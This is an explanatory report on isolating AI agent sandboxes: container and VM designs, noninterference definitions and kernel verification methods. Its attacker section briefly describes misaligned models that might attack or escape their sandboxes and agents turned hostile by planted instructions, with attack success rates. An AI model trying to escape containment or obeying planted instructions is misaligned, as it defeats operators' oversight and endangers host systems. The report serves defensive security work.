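# Formal verification of kernel and container isolation for AI sandboxes, compared with the evidence from testing

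## What keeps a sandboxed AI process apart from its host?

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a computer runs code that its operator does not trust. AI agents, language models that act by issuing commands and reading the results, need sandboxes because they run a lot of code that no human has read. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of sandboxes a day just to train agents.

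A sandbox is meant to provide isolation, which means that code in one compartment cannot change or learn about another except through permitted channels. Engineers can test for isolation or try to prove it mathematically from the software that enforces it, an approach called formal verification. Most of that software sits in the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and controls memory, processors and devices. Researchers have proved isolation for a few small systems, but nobody has proved it for Linux, whose kernel most agent sandboxes depend on.

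### What is inside the sandbox

A large model usually runs outside the sandbox, on its provider's servers. A control program, or harness, sends it text over a network, receives the commands it generates and passes them on for execution. Only the environment where those commands run needs to be confined. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, the session log and the code execution in one container. The company later moved the harness out, and it now calls the sandbox through a single function that takes a name and an input and returns a string. One reason for the change was that the old design ran model-written code in the same container as the access tokens.

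The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built its testing framework Inspect the same way. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Anthropic's customer guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, instead puts all of the coding agent Claude Code, including its harness, inside the sandbox, while the model runs elsewhere. In both cases, this report is concerned with an ordinary process, a running program with its own memory, on a computer (the host) that also holds things the process should not reach.

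### One file read, step by step

Suppose a process on a Linux machine needs to read a file for an AI model. The process runs in the processor's unprivileged mode, where the hardware blocks any instruction that would drive the disk directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. It places a number for the desired operation and a few arguments in the processor's registers, then executes a special instruction. The processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to an address that the kernel set when the machine started. The hardware enforces this step, so the process cannot choose where it enters the kernel.

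Kernel code then looks up the file's name and compares the file's permissions with the process's credentials, usually its user ID. (In traditional Unix systems, a process running as root, the superuser, bypasses these checks, as the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* explains.) If the check succeeds, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file in later calls.

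The process requests the data with a second system call. The kernel finds the data in memory or fetches it from the disk, then copies it into a buffer that belongs to the process. Page tables stop the process from reading the kernel's memory or another process's. They translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, so a process has no address for another process's memory unless its page tables contain an entry for it. The processor consults the tables at every access. If an address has no entry, or an entry that forbids the access, the processor interrupts the program and returns control to the kernel.

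Hardware enforces the mode switch and address translation, and the kernel checks permissions. But the kernel also writes the page tables, and the processor enforces them even when they are wrong, so every step of the read depends on kernel code being correct.

### The parts of a Linux container

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of it. Engineers build containers from several separate kernel features.

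Namespaces supply the restricted view. Each one gives the processes inside it what looks like their own copy of a global resource. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including namespaces for process IDs, network devices, user IDs and mount points. In the file read above, a mount namespace determines which files the name lookup can find. Control groups, or cgroups, limit and monitor how much memory, processor time and other resources a set of processes uses, according to *cgroups(7)*.

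A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before handling each system call. It accepts or refuses the call based on the call's number and arguments. The filter cannot follow pointers into memory, and a file's name reaches the kernel as a pointer, so a filter can stop a process from opening files but cannot allow or block a particular file by name. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It recommends using filters to expose less of the kernel, in combination with other controls.

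Linux also splits the power of root into separate privileges, so that a process can hold the right to configure the network, say, without the right to load code into the kernel. The split is uneven. One privilege, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the Linux man-pages allow that one could plausibly call it "the new root". (Linux manuals use the word "capabilities" for these privileges. In research on verified kernels a capability is something else, an unforgeable reference to an object together with the rights to use it.)

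Security modules such as AppArmor and Landlock add checks beyond the ordinary permission check. Landlock lets an unprivileged process restrict itself to certain directories and network ports. Wang and Zheng (2026) combined Landlock with seccomp in *Sandlock*, a sandbox for agents' commands that needs neither root nor a container. It started in about 6 milliseconds on their machine, compared with about 300 for Docker.

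The last part is the container runtime, a program such as runc that calls the kernel to create the namespaces, sets the limits, installs the filter and then starts the untrusted program. The isolation depends heavily on how the operator configures the runtime. The example hardened Docker command in Anthropic's guide has thirteen options, and the guide rates Docker's isolation strength as "setup dependent".

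However carefully the operator configures these restrictions, one kernel enforces them all, and the host and every container share it. If a system call that the filter permits has an exploitable flaw, code in any container can reach it, and an attacker who gains control of the kernel also controls the namespaces, filters and permission checks. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox built to avoid this, describe a program in an ordinary container as "only one system call away from host compromise".

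### Four arrangements and what each one trusts

A system's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For a container, this includes the host's Linux kernel. Alternatives to containers are designed to make the base smaller or harder to reach.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements the Linux system calls in the memory-safe language Go and runs as an ordinary unprivileged process. When a confined program asks to read a file, the Sentry intercepts the call. In the stricter configuration that gVisor's *Security Model* describes, the Sentry cannot open host files, so it requests a descriptor from a helper process, the Gofer, and then issues its own read to the host. Other calls never leave the sandbox at all. If a program asks for its process ID, for instance, the Sentry answers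 from a table of its own.

gVisor's developers argue that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. For flaws in system calls this is a good argument. It is weaker for flaws in how a kernel responds to hardware events, because some of those need no system call to trigger, and for side channels, where information leaks through effects such as the time an operation takes. Against both, gVisor relies on the host and the hardware. The extra layer also costs speed: Anthropic puts simple system calls at about twice their normal duration and some file-heavy work at 10 to 200 times.

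A virtual machine moves the boundary down to the hardware. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines, each with its own kernel, on one computer. Kata Containers gives each pod, a small group of containers, its own virtual machine. Firecracker omits most of the devices that a conventional virtual machine imitates, and can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of additional memory. Inside the virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the file read and checks permissions. When the guest needs data from its virtual disk, the processor leaves the virtual machine and software on the host reads the file that holds the disk's contents. The hypervisor also writes a second layer of page tables, which keeps the guest within its own share of physical memory even if an attacker has taken over the guest kernel.

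Red Hat, which sells a product based on Kata, locates the boundary in the processor's virtualization features and the hypervisor that uses them. The trusted computing base then includes the hypervisor and the code that emulates devices, but not the guest kernel. On a Linux host, the hypervisor is normally KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. The confined program can reach far less of the host kernel than a container can, but a flaw in the part it does reach is just as serious. gVisor's developers point out that device code can be more complicated than a simple system call, and Anthropic warns against assuming that virtual machines are automatically more secure than gVisor.

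A microkernel handles little more than memory mappings, scheduling and message passing, while file systems and device drivers run as unprivileged processes. To read a file, a program sends a message to a file server. A microkernel such as seL4 checks only that the program holds a capability to send that message, and the file server determines whether the program may read the file. A microkernel can be thousands of lines long, while Linux has millions, which is why the main proofs of isolation concern microkernels. However, a microkernel does not provide the Linux system calls that agents' programs use, so software running on top of it has to supply them.

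| Arrangement | What handles the program's system calls | What must work for the host to stay safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container (runc, Docker) | The host's Linux kernel | The host kernel, the runtime and its settings, the processor |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The Sentry | The Sentry or, if it fails, the restricted set of host calls open to it; also the Gofer, the runtime, the host's handling of hardware events, the processor |
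| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | A guest Linux kernel | The hypervisor, usually including part of the host's Linux kernel; the device code; the processor |
| Microkernel (seL4) | Server processes, or a guest Linux on top | The microkernel, any servers that compartments share, the initial allocation of capabilities, the processor |

AI companies use the first three, sometimes within one product range. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes using gVisor for code that runs on the claude.ai website, bubblewrap (a small tool that builds a sandbox out of namespaces) for Claude Code on Linux, and a full virtual machine for the desktop agent Cowork. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex is sandboxed in managed containers in the cloud, and with bubblewrap and seccomp on a user's own Linux machine. UK AISI offers Docker and Kubernetes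 containers for its evaluations and reserves virtual machines for the high-risk ones.

### The attacker

How well any of these arrangements works depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about who attacks and how. For AI sandboxes, the safe assumption is that the confined code is arbitrary, hostile and able to attack repeatedly. It may execute any unprivileged instruction and make any system call with any arguments, in any order and from several threads at once. It has no physical access to the machine and starts with no control over the host.

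Most agents are not hostile most of the time. In August 2025 UK AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern. But the institute also runs evaluations that ask models to escape, and is researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes unasked. An agent can also turn hostile through no fault in its training if it follows instructions planted in a web page or file, and the kernel receives the same system calls whatever the agent's motive.

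A defence that nearly always works can still fail against repeated attacks. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of planted instructions from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Those figures concern a model's judgement. With a kernel flaw, an attacker may search for a long time without success and then have a method that works on every machine with the same kernel.

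Many practical designs assume a weaker attacker. Wang and Zheng treat the host kernel as trusted and put kernel vulnerabilities and side channels out of scope. That is reasonable for a tool meant to stop a stray command from deleting a developer's files, but a proof of isolation would have to establish that the kernel can be trusted.

### Proof and test

A proof covers all behaviours of a model of the system, while a test covers some behaviours of the real one.

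Formal verification needs a mathematical model of how the code behaves and a specification that defines mathematically what the system may do. The verifier proves that the specification allows every behaviour of the model, including cases nobody thought of, and software checks the proof. A system call with three 64-bit arguments has 2<sup>192</sup> possible combinations of argument values, far too many to test, but a proof can cover them all by using symbols in place of particular numbers. The proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model matches it. If the model omits how long operations take, for example, the proof does not rule out timing leaks.

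Testing means running the real system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the intended ones. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 programming tasks under both gVisor and runc, and after repairs the pass rates were 86.91% and 86.78%. The comparison exposed real errors in gVisor, including a missing system call, without requiring a model of the processor or the compiler. However, it tested whether ordinary programs work, not whether gVisor can contain a program written to attack it. For security, gVisor's developers also fuzz the Sentry continuously, feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to try to provoke a fault. Fuzzing can prove that a fault exists, but a week without finding one does not show that the remaining inputs are safe.

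## What would a proof of isolation have to state?

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "code in the sandbox cannot affect or spy on anything outside it" is not exact. The search for a better one goes back at least to Lampson (1973), who asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could safely run a stranger's program on private data. Systems could already stop the program from opening the customer's other files. Lampson wanted to stop it from passing on even the data the customer had given it, and called this the confinement problem. The same problem arises whenever an agent's harness passes data to code that nobody has read.

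Lampson listed ways for the data to get out. The program could write it to a file or send it in a message. It could also encode it in the existence of a temporary file, in the bill for its services, or in the load it put on the machine, which another program can gauge from its own speed. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program, a rule Lampson called total isolation, would close all these channels. But Lampson considered the rule impractical because it also forbids calls to the kernel. The alternative is to trust the kernel, list every channel through it and block each one. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list them all for even a moderately complex system. A proof that covers only the listed channels misses any others, so the statement to be proved has to cover channels that nobody has thought of.

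### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

The developers of seL4 divide isolation into three properties. Integrity means that a compartment's state cannot change without permission. For a single step, this means that if an action by compartment A takes the system from state s to state s′, then A has the right to alter every object whose contents differ between s and s′. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) describes this as an upper bound on writes. The paper also sets an upper bound on how rights may change, since otherwise code in A could acquire the right to write to another compartment's memory and then use it without breaking the rule.

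Confidentiality means that nobody can learn a compartment's state without permission. Learning the state includes more than reading it directly, as Lampson's examples show. Availability means that one compartment cannot interfere with another's access to resources. A program that uses all of a machine's memory violates availability even if it never learns or changes another compartment's state.

These properties need different kinds of proof. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every partial execution has some continuation that satisfies it. Verifiers prove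 safety with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. They typically prove liveness by finding a quantity that shrinks as the program makes progress and cannot shrink forever.

Integrity is a safety property, because an unauthorised write happens at a definite step. A guarantee that every memory request eventually gets an answer is a liveness property, but it is weak, since an answer after a year would satisfy it. A guarantee that every request gets an answer within 10 milliseconds is more useful to a sandbox operator, and it is a safety property, because a missed deadline is an identifiable bad event.

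Confidentiality fits neither class. Suppose a program in B asks the kernel for a number and receives 9. Whether that leaks anything about A depends on what the answer would have been if A had behaved differently, and the run doesn't show that. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a requirement like this, which applies to a system's whole set of possible runs, a hyperproperty. A tester can find an unauthorised write in a complete log of one run, but has to compare at least two runs to find a leak.

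### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) turned that comparison into a definition, which they called noninterference. The version below follows Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*.

The system is a machine with a set of states, starting in state s<sub>0</sub>. An action is anything a program can do, such as a system call or a write to memory. If the machine is in state s and a program performs action a, then step(s, a) is the next state and output(s, a) is the result that the program receives. For a sequence of actions α, run(s, α) is the state that the machine reaches by performing them in order. Every action belongs to a compartment, or domain, written dom(a). A policy lists which domains may influence which others. Finally, purge(α, v) is the sequence α after deletion of every action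 by a domain that may not influence v. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s<sub>0</sub>, α), a) = output(run(s<sub>0</sub>, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

The equation compares the results of the same program performing the same action after two different histories. Every domain has acted beforehand on the left side, while on the right side the domains that may not influence the program have never acted. If the two results are always equal, what the program observes does not depend on whether those domains acted.

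If A can affect any result that B receives, whether through a file, an error code or the number of a new process, the equation fails for some sequence, so the definition doesn't need to list channels. If the equation holds for every sequence, A's activity stays secret from B and A cannot affect B's results. To isolate the two from each other, the equation must also hold with A as the observer. The definition covers timing channels only if the model's outputs include the time.

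### Ten pages of memory

Suppose containers A and B draw memory from a shared pool of 10 free pages, where a page is a small block of fixed size. Either container can take a page or read the number of free pages. The policy forbids either container from influencing the other.

Let α consist of one action, in which A takes a page. B then asks how many pages are free and gets the answer 9. To check the equation, we delete A's action. The purged sequence is empty, so all 10 pages are still free and B gets the answer 10. Since 9 ≠ 10, noninterference fails. Nobody has touched B's memory or read A's, and an access check would find nothing wrong. But A can leave any number of pages from 0 to 10 free, so it can send B one of 11 messages, or about 3.5 bits, each time B asks.

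Even without the query, A could signal to B by taking either nine pages or all ten, since B could try to take one and see whether the attempt succeeds. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues list this kind of exhaustion among the common channels in kernel interfaces in *Nickel*, a framework for designing and verifying kernels that control information flow. Exhaustion also breaks availability, since B gets no memory if A has taken it all.

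Suppose each container now has a fixed quota of 5 pages, and a query returns only what remains of the caller's own quota. If A takes a page and B then queries, B receives the answer 5. B receives the same answer when A's action is deleted, so this sequence passes the test. Noninterference requires every possible sequence to pass, and there are infinitely many.

### From whole runs to single steps

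Goguen and Meseguer found a way to avoid checking sequences, known as unwinding. In Rushby's version, the verifier first defines when two states look the same to B, and then proves three conditions on single steps:

- Output consistency: if two states look the same to B, any action by B returns the same result in both.
- Local respect: if A may not influence B, then after any action by A the state looks the same to B as it did before.
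- Step consistency: if two states look the same to B, they still look the same to B after the same action in each.

These conditions are enough, as a proof by induction shows for sequences of any length. The proof compares the full sequence with the purged one, both run from the same starting state. If the purge keeps an action, both runs perform it, and step consistency keeps them looking alike to B. If the purge deletes an action, only the full run performs it, and by local respect B sees no change. The two runs therefore look alike to B when they end, and by output consistency B's next action returns the same result in both.

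For the containers with quotas, let two states look the same to B if B has the same number of pages left in both. B's queries return that number, and B's requests succeed exactly when it is above zero, so output consistency holds. A's actions never change the number, so local respect holds. If the number is equal in two states, a request by B lowers it by one in both or fails in both, and no other action changes it, so step consistency holds. This proves isolation for every possible sequence of actions.

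The same attempt fails for the common pool. B's query returns 10 in one state and 9 in another, so output consistency requires these states to look different to B. But A can move the system from the first to the second by taking a page, which violates local respect. No other definition of "looks the same" would make the proof work. Rushby also proved the converse, that every system satisfying noninterference has some definition for which all three conditions hold.

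Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues point out that a fixed quota restricts programs if it is too low and wastes memory if it is too high. Their kernel, NiStar, arranges quotas in a hierarchy and lets a thread move quota between two parts of the hierarchy only if the policy gives the thread access to both.

Noninterference hides even the fact that A has acted, which is sometimes more than a system needs. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, separates the unwinding conditions into one for confidentiality and one for integrity, which is essentially Rushby's local respect. The confidentiality condition alone is equivalent to a weaker property called nonleakage, under which B may find out that A acted but not what A's data contain. In *seL4*, their later paper on the microkernel itself, they chose nonleakage because the scheduler follows a fixed timetable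 that every compartment may know, so there was no point in hiding whose turn it had been.

### How a correct implementation can leak

Verifiers often prove noninterference about an abstract specification, which is much simpler than the kernel's code. They then prove separately that the code refines the specification, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. Integrity carries over to the code automatically, because the code can't make an unauthorised write if the specification allows none. Confidentiality may not carry over.

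Suppose the quotas stay at 5, but both containers draw from one stock of pages numbered 1 to 10, and each sees the numbers of the pages it receives. Under the specification, a container within its quota receives any free page. This is harmless, because B's first page could be any of the ten whether A has taken nothing or one page, since A's page could be any of the others. Code that always hands out the lowest-numbered free page refines the specification, because that page is free. But with this code, B's first page is page 1 if A has taken nothing and page 2 if A has taken one.

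The trouble comes from nondeterminism: the specification leaves a choice open, and the programmer settled it in a way that depends on A's secret. Clarkson and Schneider give an even smaller example, a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a system that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement of the first.

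Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by using a stricter form of noninterference, which they proved is preserved by refinement. A specification can satisfy it only if it leaves open no choice whose result a domain can see. "Any free page" fails this condition, so the verifier finds the problem in the specification and has to settle the choice there. One solution is to reserve pages 1 to 5 for A and 6 to 10 for B, and give each container its own lowest free page. B's first page is then always page 6. Specifying "the lowest free page of all" would still leak, but the leak would be in the specification, where the unwinding conditions expose it.

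Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe two other solutions. The kernel can let the calling program choose the page, or hide physical page numbers so that programs see only virtual addresses. Murray and colleagues spent about 23 of their information-flow project's 51 person-months making seL4's specification more deterministic. They could leave a choice open only where the kernel never reveals the result to a program.

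### Flows that the policy allows

An agent that could influence nothing outside its sandbox would be useless, since even its answers have to leave it. Suppose agent A may send data to the internet, N, only through a gateway, G, which inspects the data. The natural policy is that A may influence G, G may influence N, and A may not influence N.

Goguen and Meseguer's original definition cannot express this. Its test purges all of A's actions, including the messages that G was supposed to pass on, so N observes something different and a correct system fails. If the policy instead allows A to influence N, the system passes, but so does one in which A bypasses the gateway.

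Haigh and Young, whose definition Rushby adopts, solved this in the 1980s by having the purge delete fewer actions. For observer N, the purge keeps an action by A if a later action by G could have carried its effects to N, and deletes it otherwise. This is called intransitive noninterference, because permission to influence does not pass along the chain from A to N. Step consistency also becomes weaker, applying only when two states look the same to both the observer and the acting domain. G can therefore deliberately release information that N had not seen before, which is called declassification.

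The definition is still open to dispute. Murray and colleagues cite Ron van der Meyden's argument that such definitions are too weak for some intransitive policies. But van der Meyden also showed that Rushby's unwinding conditions are strong enough for some of the stricter alternatives.

A proof of intransitive noninterference would establish that all information from A to N goes through G, but nothing about what G lets through. If G forwards everything it receives, the theorem is still true and the agent can send any secret it has to anyone. Rushby's example has an encryption unit and a bypass for message headers in place of the gateway, and he treats specifying those components as a separate problem.

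A scheduler can accidentally let information pass between any two processes. It influences every process by deciding when each one runs, and processes may be able to influence it in turn, for instance by creating many threads. Murray and colleagues exclude this by forbidding any flow of information into the scheduler. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues' policy for a small kernel called NiKOS allows it, because information may flow between two domains if they are the same process or if one of them is the scheduler. Both kernels count as isolating their processes, but under different policies.

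### Functional correctness is not enough

Functional correctness means that code does what its specification says and nothing else. It does not imply isolation, as the common pool shows. If the specification defines the query's result as the number of free pages in the pool, code that returns 9 after A has taken a page is correct but still leaks. Any other code that meets the specification leaks in the same way.

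The developers of seL4 finished proving its functional correctness in 2009, but the theorems about integrity and confidentiality came later. Murray and Sewell concede in *Above and beyond* that a cynic could read the 2009 result as showing only that the kernel has no bugs beyond those in its specification or the C compiler.

Isolation does not imply functional correctness either. A kernel that returns zero for every system call and does nothing else satisfies noninterference. A useful sandbox needs both isolation and functional correctness, and the proof of functional correctness also connects a security theorem about the specification to the code that runs.

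### What a container's specification would have to settle

The page example had one shared object. Linux containers share a kernel with many, and a specification would have to say which ones each container can affect or observe. Some are easy to overlook. For example, a program in a container can by default read how much memory is free on the whole machine, which is the common pool from the page example. A cgroup's memory limit does not prevent this, because it caps how much memory a container may use without reserving that amount for it.

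The kernel's own records count as shared objects too. Rushby traces a weakness in Bell and La Padula's influential security model of the 1970s to its failure to treat access-control tables as objects. The model therefore placed no limit on information that flowed through those tables, and two of its standard operations leaked information. Murray and colleagues found a similar problem in seL4, which deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. The effect of deleting a capability therefore depended on whether another compartment held one to the same object. They had to restrict how the system may be set up to prevent this dependence between compartments.

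Next, the specification would have to list the permitted flows. An agent's container normally has to return results to the harness, and it may need to download packages or share a directory with a second container. The list must include enough flows for a useful system to satisfy the theorem, but if it includes too many, the theorem guarantees little. The specification would also have to give the direction of each flow. A container with read-only access to a shared directory should not be able to influence whoever writes to it, but the reader can still signal the writer by locking a file, as one of Lampson's examples shows.

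Someone also has to write the policy, and no proof can check that it matches what they meant. As seL4's developers put it, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues therefore count the policy as part of the trusted computing base and advise developers to audit it carefully.

In the configuration that Murray and colleagues verified, one initial program starts with complete authority, creates the compartments, hands out capabilities and then destroys itself. Their theorem applies from then on, when no remaining program can change the policy. On a container platform, the management software keeps running. It starts new containers, moves memory between them and changes their limits in response to load. The specification would have to include this manager as a domain with its own permitted flows. For example, if the manager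 raises container B's memory limit whenever container A is idle, code in B can infer from that limit whether A is busy.

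## Which proof methods work on kernel code?

There are six main methods for showing that a kernel's code satisfies its specification. They differ in how much human work they require, what they guarantee, and which kernels they can handle.

### A system call that maps memory

One small function, `map`, is enough to compare the methods. A process calls `map` to place one of its frames, which are page-sized blocks of physical memory, at an address. The process chooses the frame f and the address a, and the kernel fills in p, the number of the calling process. Suppose the kernel records in `owner[f]` which process owns frame f, and in `table[p][a]` which frame process p reaches at address a. Real page tables are trees, but a flat array is enough for this example.

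```c
int map(int p, int a, int f) {
    if (!in_range(p, a, f)) return ERROR;
    if (owner[f] != p)      return ERROR;   // ownership check
    table[p][a] = f;
    return OK;
}
```

The invariant is that each frame has at most one owner and each page-table entry points only to a frame that its process owns. The first part holds automatically because `owner[f]` has room for only one process. The second part means that whenever `table[p][a]` holds f, `owner[f]` equals p.

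Without the ownership check, the kernel would let process A map frame 7 at address 3 even when process B owns that frame. A could then read and overwrite B's memory. A test suite in which processes map only their own frames would still pass.

Most of the methods build on the Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}. It means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds when C finishes. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the example {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}. If {P} F {R} and {R} G {Q} both hold, then {P} F; G {Q} also holds, so a verifier can prove each function separately and combine the results.

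The triple to prove for `map` has the invariant as both precondition and postcondition. If `map` returns an error, it has changed nothing, and if it succeeds, it has changed one entry, so the verifier only has to prove that `owner[f]` equals p. The ownership check establishes this, and the proof fails without it. Every other system call has to preserve the invariant too. A call that frees a frame but leaves a page-table entry pointing to it would break the invariant even if `map` were correct.

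### Interactive proof by refinement

In interactive proof, a person writes the proof and a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks every step. For a kernel, this is usually a refinement proof. The specification of `map` might treat the page tables as a mathematical function from processes and addresses to frames. Under this specification, `map` would change one value of the function if the caller owns the frame, and otherwise change nothing.

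The verifier then defines a relation R between states of the specification and states of the code. For every specification state s, code state c and input x, the proof has to show:

if R(s, c) and Inv(c), then R(spec(s, x), code(c, x)) and Inv(code(c, x)).

Here Inv is the invariant, and spec and code give the next state at each level. If the specification leaves a choice open, it only has to allow some state that matches the code's. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used two refinement steps, from the abstract specification to an executable specification and from there to the C code. The executable specification contained the data structures they expected in the C code.

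If the code of `map` lacks the ownership check, it behaves differently from the specification when B owns the frame. The proof then contains a goal that does not follow from the assumptions, so Isabelle will not accept it, but a person has to work out whether the code is wrong or the argument is incomplete. If the specification lacks the check as well, the refinement proof succeeds, and the error appears only when someone tries to prove the invariant about the specification.

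With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, a person supplies the specifications, the invariants and most of the proof. About 80% of the properties Klein and colleagues proved concerned preserving invariants. For example, if the scheduler keeps its queues in linked lists, the proof must show that no pointer operation in the kernel damages those lists. The resulting theorem covers every input and data structures of any size, and it can express almost any property. A small, independent program can recheck an Isabelle proof, so nobody has to trust the whole proof assistant.

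Klein and colleagues avoided most concurrency by verifying a kernel that runs on one processor with interrupts mostly disabled, so other code can rarely run in the middle of a kernel operation. Interactive proof can handle more concurrency than this. In *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019) credit an extension of CertiKOS, a kernel verified in Rocq, with the first functional correctness proof of a concurrent kernel. The main limit on interactive proof is labour. The single-processor version of CertiKOS has about 200,000 lines of specification and proof, and seL4's functional correctness proof took about 11 person-years.

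### Separation logic for concurrent code

Suppose one processor runs `map` for A while another runs a call that removes A's entries for frame 7 and gives the frame to B. If the transfer happens after `map` has checked the owner but before it writes the entry, A gains access to B's frame, even though both functions are correct when they run alone.

Separation logic deals with this by making assertions about who may use which memory. The assertion x ↦ v means that location x holds the value v and that the code has the right to access x. P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for separate pieces of memory, so two threads cannot both have full rights to x. This leads to a rule for checking each thread alone:

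if {P<sub>1</sub>} C<sub>1</sub> {Q<sub>1</sub>} and {P<sub>2</sub>} C<sub>2</sub> {Q<sub>2</sub>}, then {P<sub>1</sub> ∗ P<sub>2</sub>} C<sub>1</sub> ‖ C<sub>2</sub> {Q<sub>1</sub> ∗ Q<sub>2</sub>},

where C<sub>1</sub> ‖ C<sub>2</sub> runs both threads at once. Neither thread can touch the memory that the other's proof relies on, so the verifier never has to consider the orders in which their steps might interleave.

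Kernel threads share data, usually behind locks. The verifier attaches an invariant to each lock. A thread that takes the lock may access the data and assume the invariant holds, but it must restore the invariant before releasing the lock. For `map`, the lock protects both arrays. If the ownership check is missing, the verifier cannot prove that the invariant holds when the thread releases the lock.

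The proof also fails if `map` checks the owner, releases the lock and takes it again before writing the entry. When the thread releases the lock, it gives up its right to `owner[7]`, so the earlier check no longer guarantees that A owns the frame. A proof that treated `map` as a single uninterrupted step would miss this error.

Iris is a framework for separation logic in Rocq that also handles more complicated sharing, including code without locks. A person still has to decide who owns what, write the specifications and guide the proof. In *Corten*, Farka, Abate and colleagues (2026) used Iris to build a verifier for Rust, a language whose compiler already prevents many memory errors. Their automation made proofs two to four times shorter on a set of artificial tests. In their realistic example, they proved memory safety for a memory allocator of about 300 lines. Their model hides how values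 are laid out in bytes, but lock-free operations and device registers depend on that layout, and kernels use both.

### Verifiers built on SMT solvers

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. Dafny (which has its own programming language) and Verus (which works on Rust) use solvers to find most of the proof. A person states what each function requires and ensures, and supplies an invariant for each loop. The tool turns the code and annotations into formulas that each describe a possible violation. If the solver shows that none can be satisfied, the code meets its annotations.

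For `map`, the formula requires the invariant to hold beforehand, all the checks to pass, and the invariant to fail after the assignment. No values satisfy all three conditions. If the ownership check is deleted, the formula no longer requires `owner[f]` to equal p, so A mapping B's frame 7 satisfies it. The tool then rejects the function and reports the condition it could not prove.

The tool can also reject correct code, because the invariant covers every process and address and the solver may not find the particular ones that matter. Nelson and colleagues report that slow Dafny proofs can be hard to diagnose, and that the fix may be to tell the solver by hand which cases to try. Komodo is a small security monitor verified with Dafny. Its developers limited most procedures to ten instructions so that verification stayed fast enough.

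Nonlinear arithmetic also complicates proofs, because solvers cannot handle it directly and someone has to supply intermediate steps. *KVerus* (2026) describes this problem in the Verus proofs for CortenMM, a memory-management system unrelated to Corten. The proofs model the page table as a four-level tree with 512 branches at each node, and relating the tree to addresses takes nonlinear arithmetic.

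Annotations for a solver-based verifier such as Dafny are much shorter than an interactive proof. Ironclad, a set of applications and a kernel verified mostly with Dafny, needed 4.8 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 20 for seL4. However, the solver, a large program, becomes part of the trusted computing base.

For concurrent code, a Verus user can describe the design as a state machine and prove that every transition preserves its invariants. Verus also has what *Verus* (2023) calls linear ghost types, which are permissions that exist only in the proof and that code cannot duplicate, much like ownership in separation logic. Researchers have used Verus on a whole kernel, Atmosphere, which the benchmark *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) cites.

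### Push-button verification

Push-button verification removes the need for annotations by restricting the kernel. The verifier runs each system call with symbols in place of the inputs and the starting state, follows every branch and unrolls every loop. The result is a formula for the call's complete effect, which a solver checks against the specification. Unrolling never ends if a loop has no fixed limit, so every kernel operation must finish in a bounded number of steps.

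*Hyperkernel* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, 2017) redesigned xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, to meet this requirement. The Unix call `dup`, for example, copies a file descriptor to the lowest unused number, which the kernel has to search for. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number and the kernel only checks that it is free. Programs choose their own memory pages in the same way, and they build a page table through four separate calls, one for each level. When a process ends, other programs reclaim its pages one call at a time, which moves the loop out of the kernel.

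The bound limits the number of steps, not the amount of memory. When Nelson and colleagues raised the maximum number of pages a hundredfold, verification did not slow noticeably.

They wrote 804 lines specifying what each call does and 263 lines of general properties. One property is that any page a process can write to through its page tables belongs only to that process, which is nearly the same as the invariant for `map`. They also related the code's data to the specification's and stated which values the kernel's own variables may take, but they wrote no proof steps. The Z3 solver checked all 50 system calls and other handlers in about 15 minutes on eight processor cores. The project took several researchers about a year, most of it spent trying out designs. By the end, one of them could verify a new system call within an hour of writing it.

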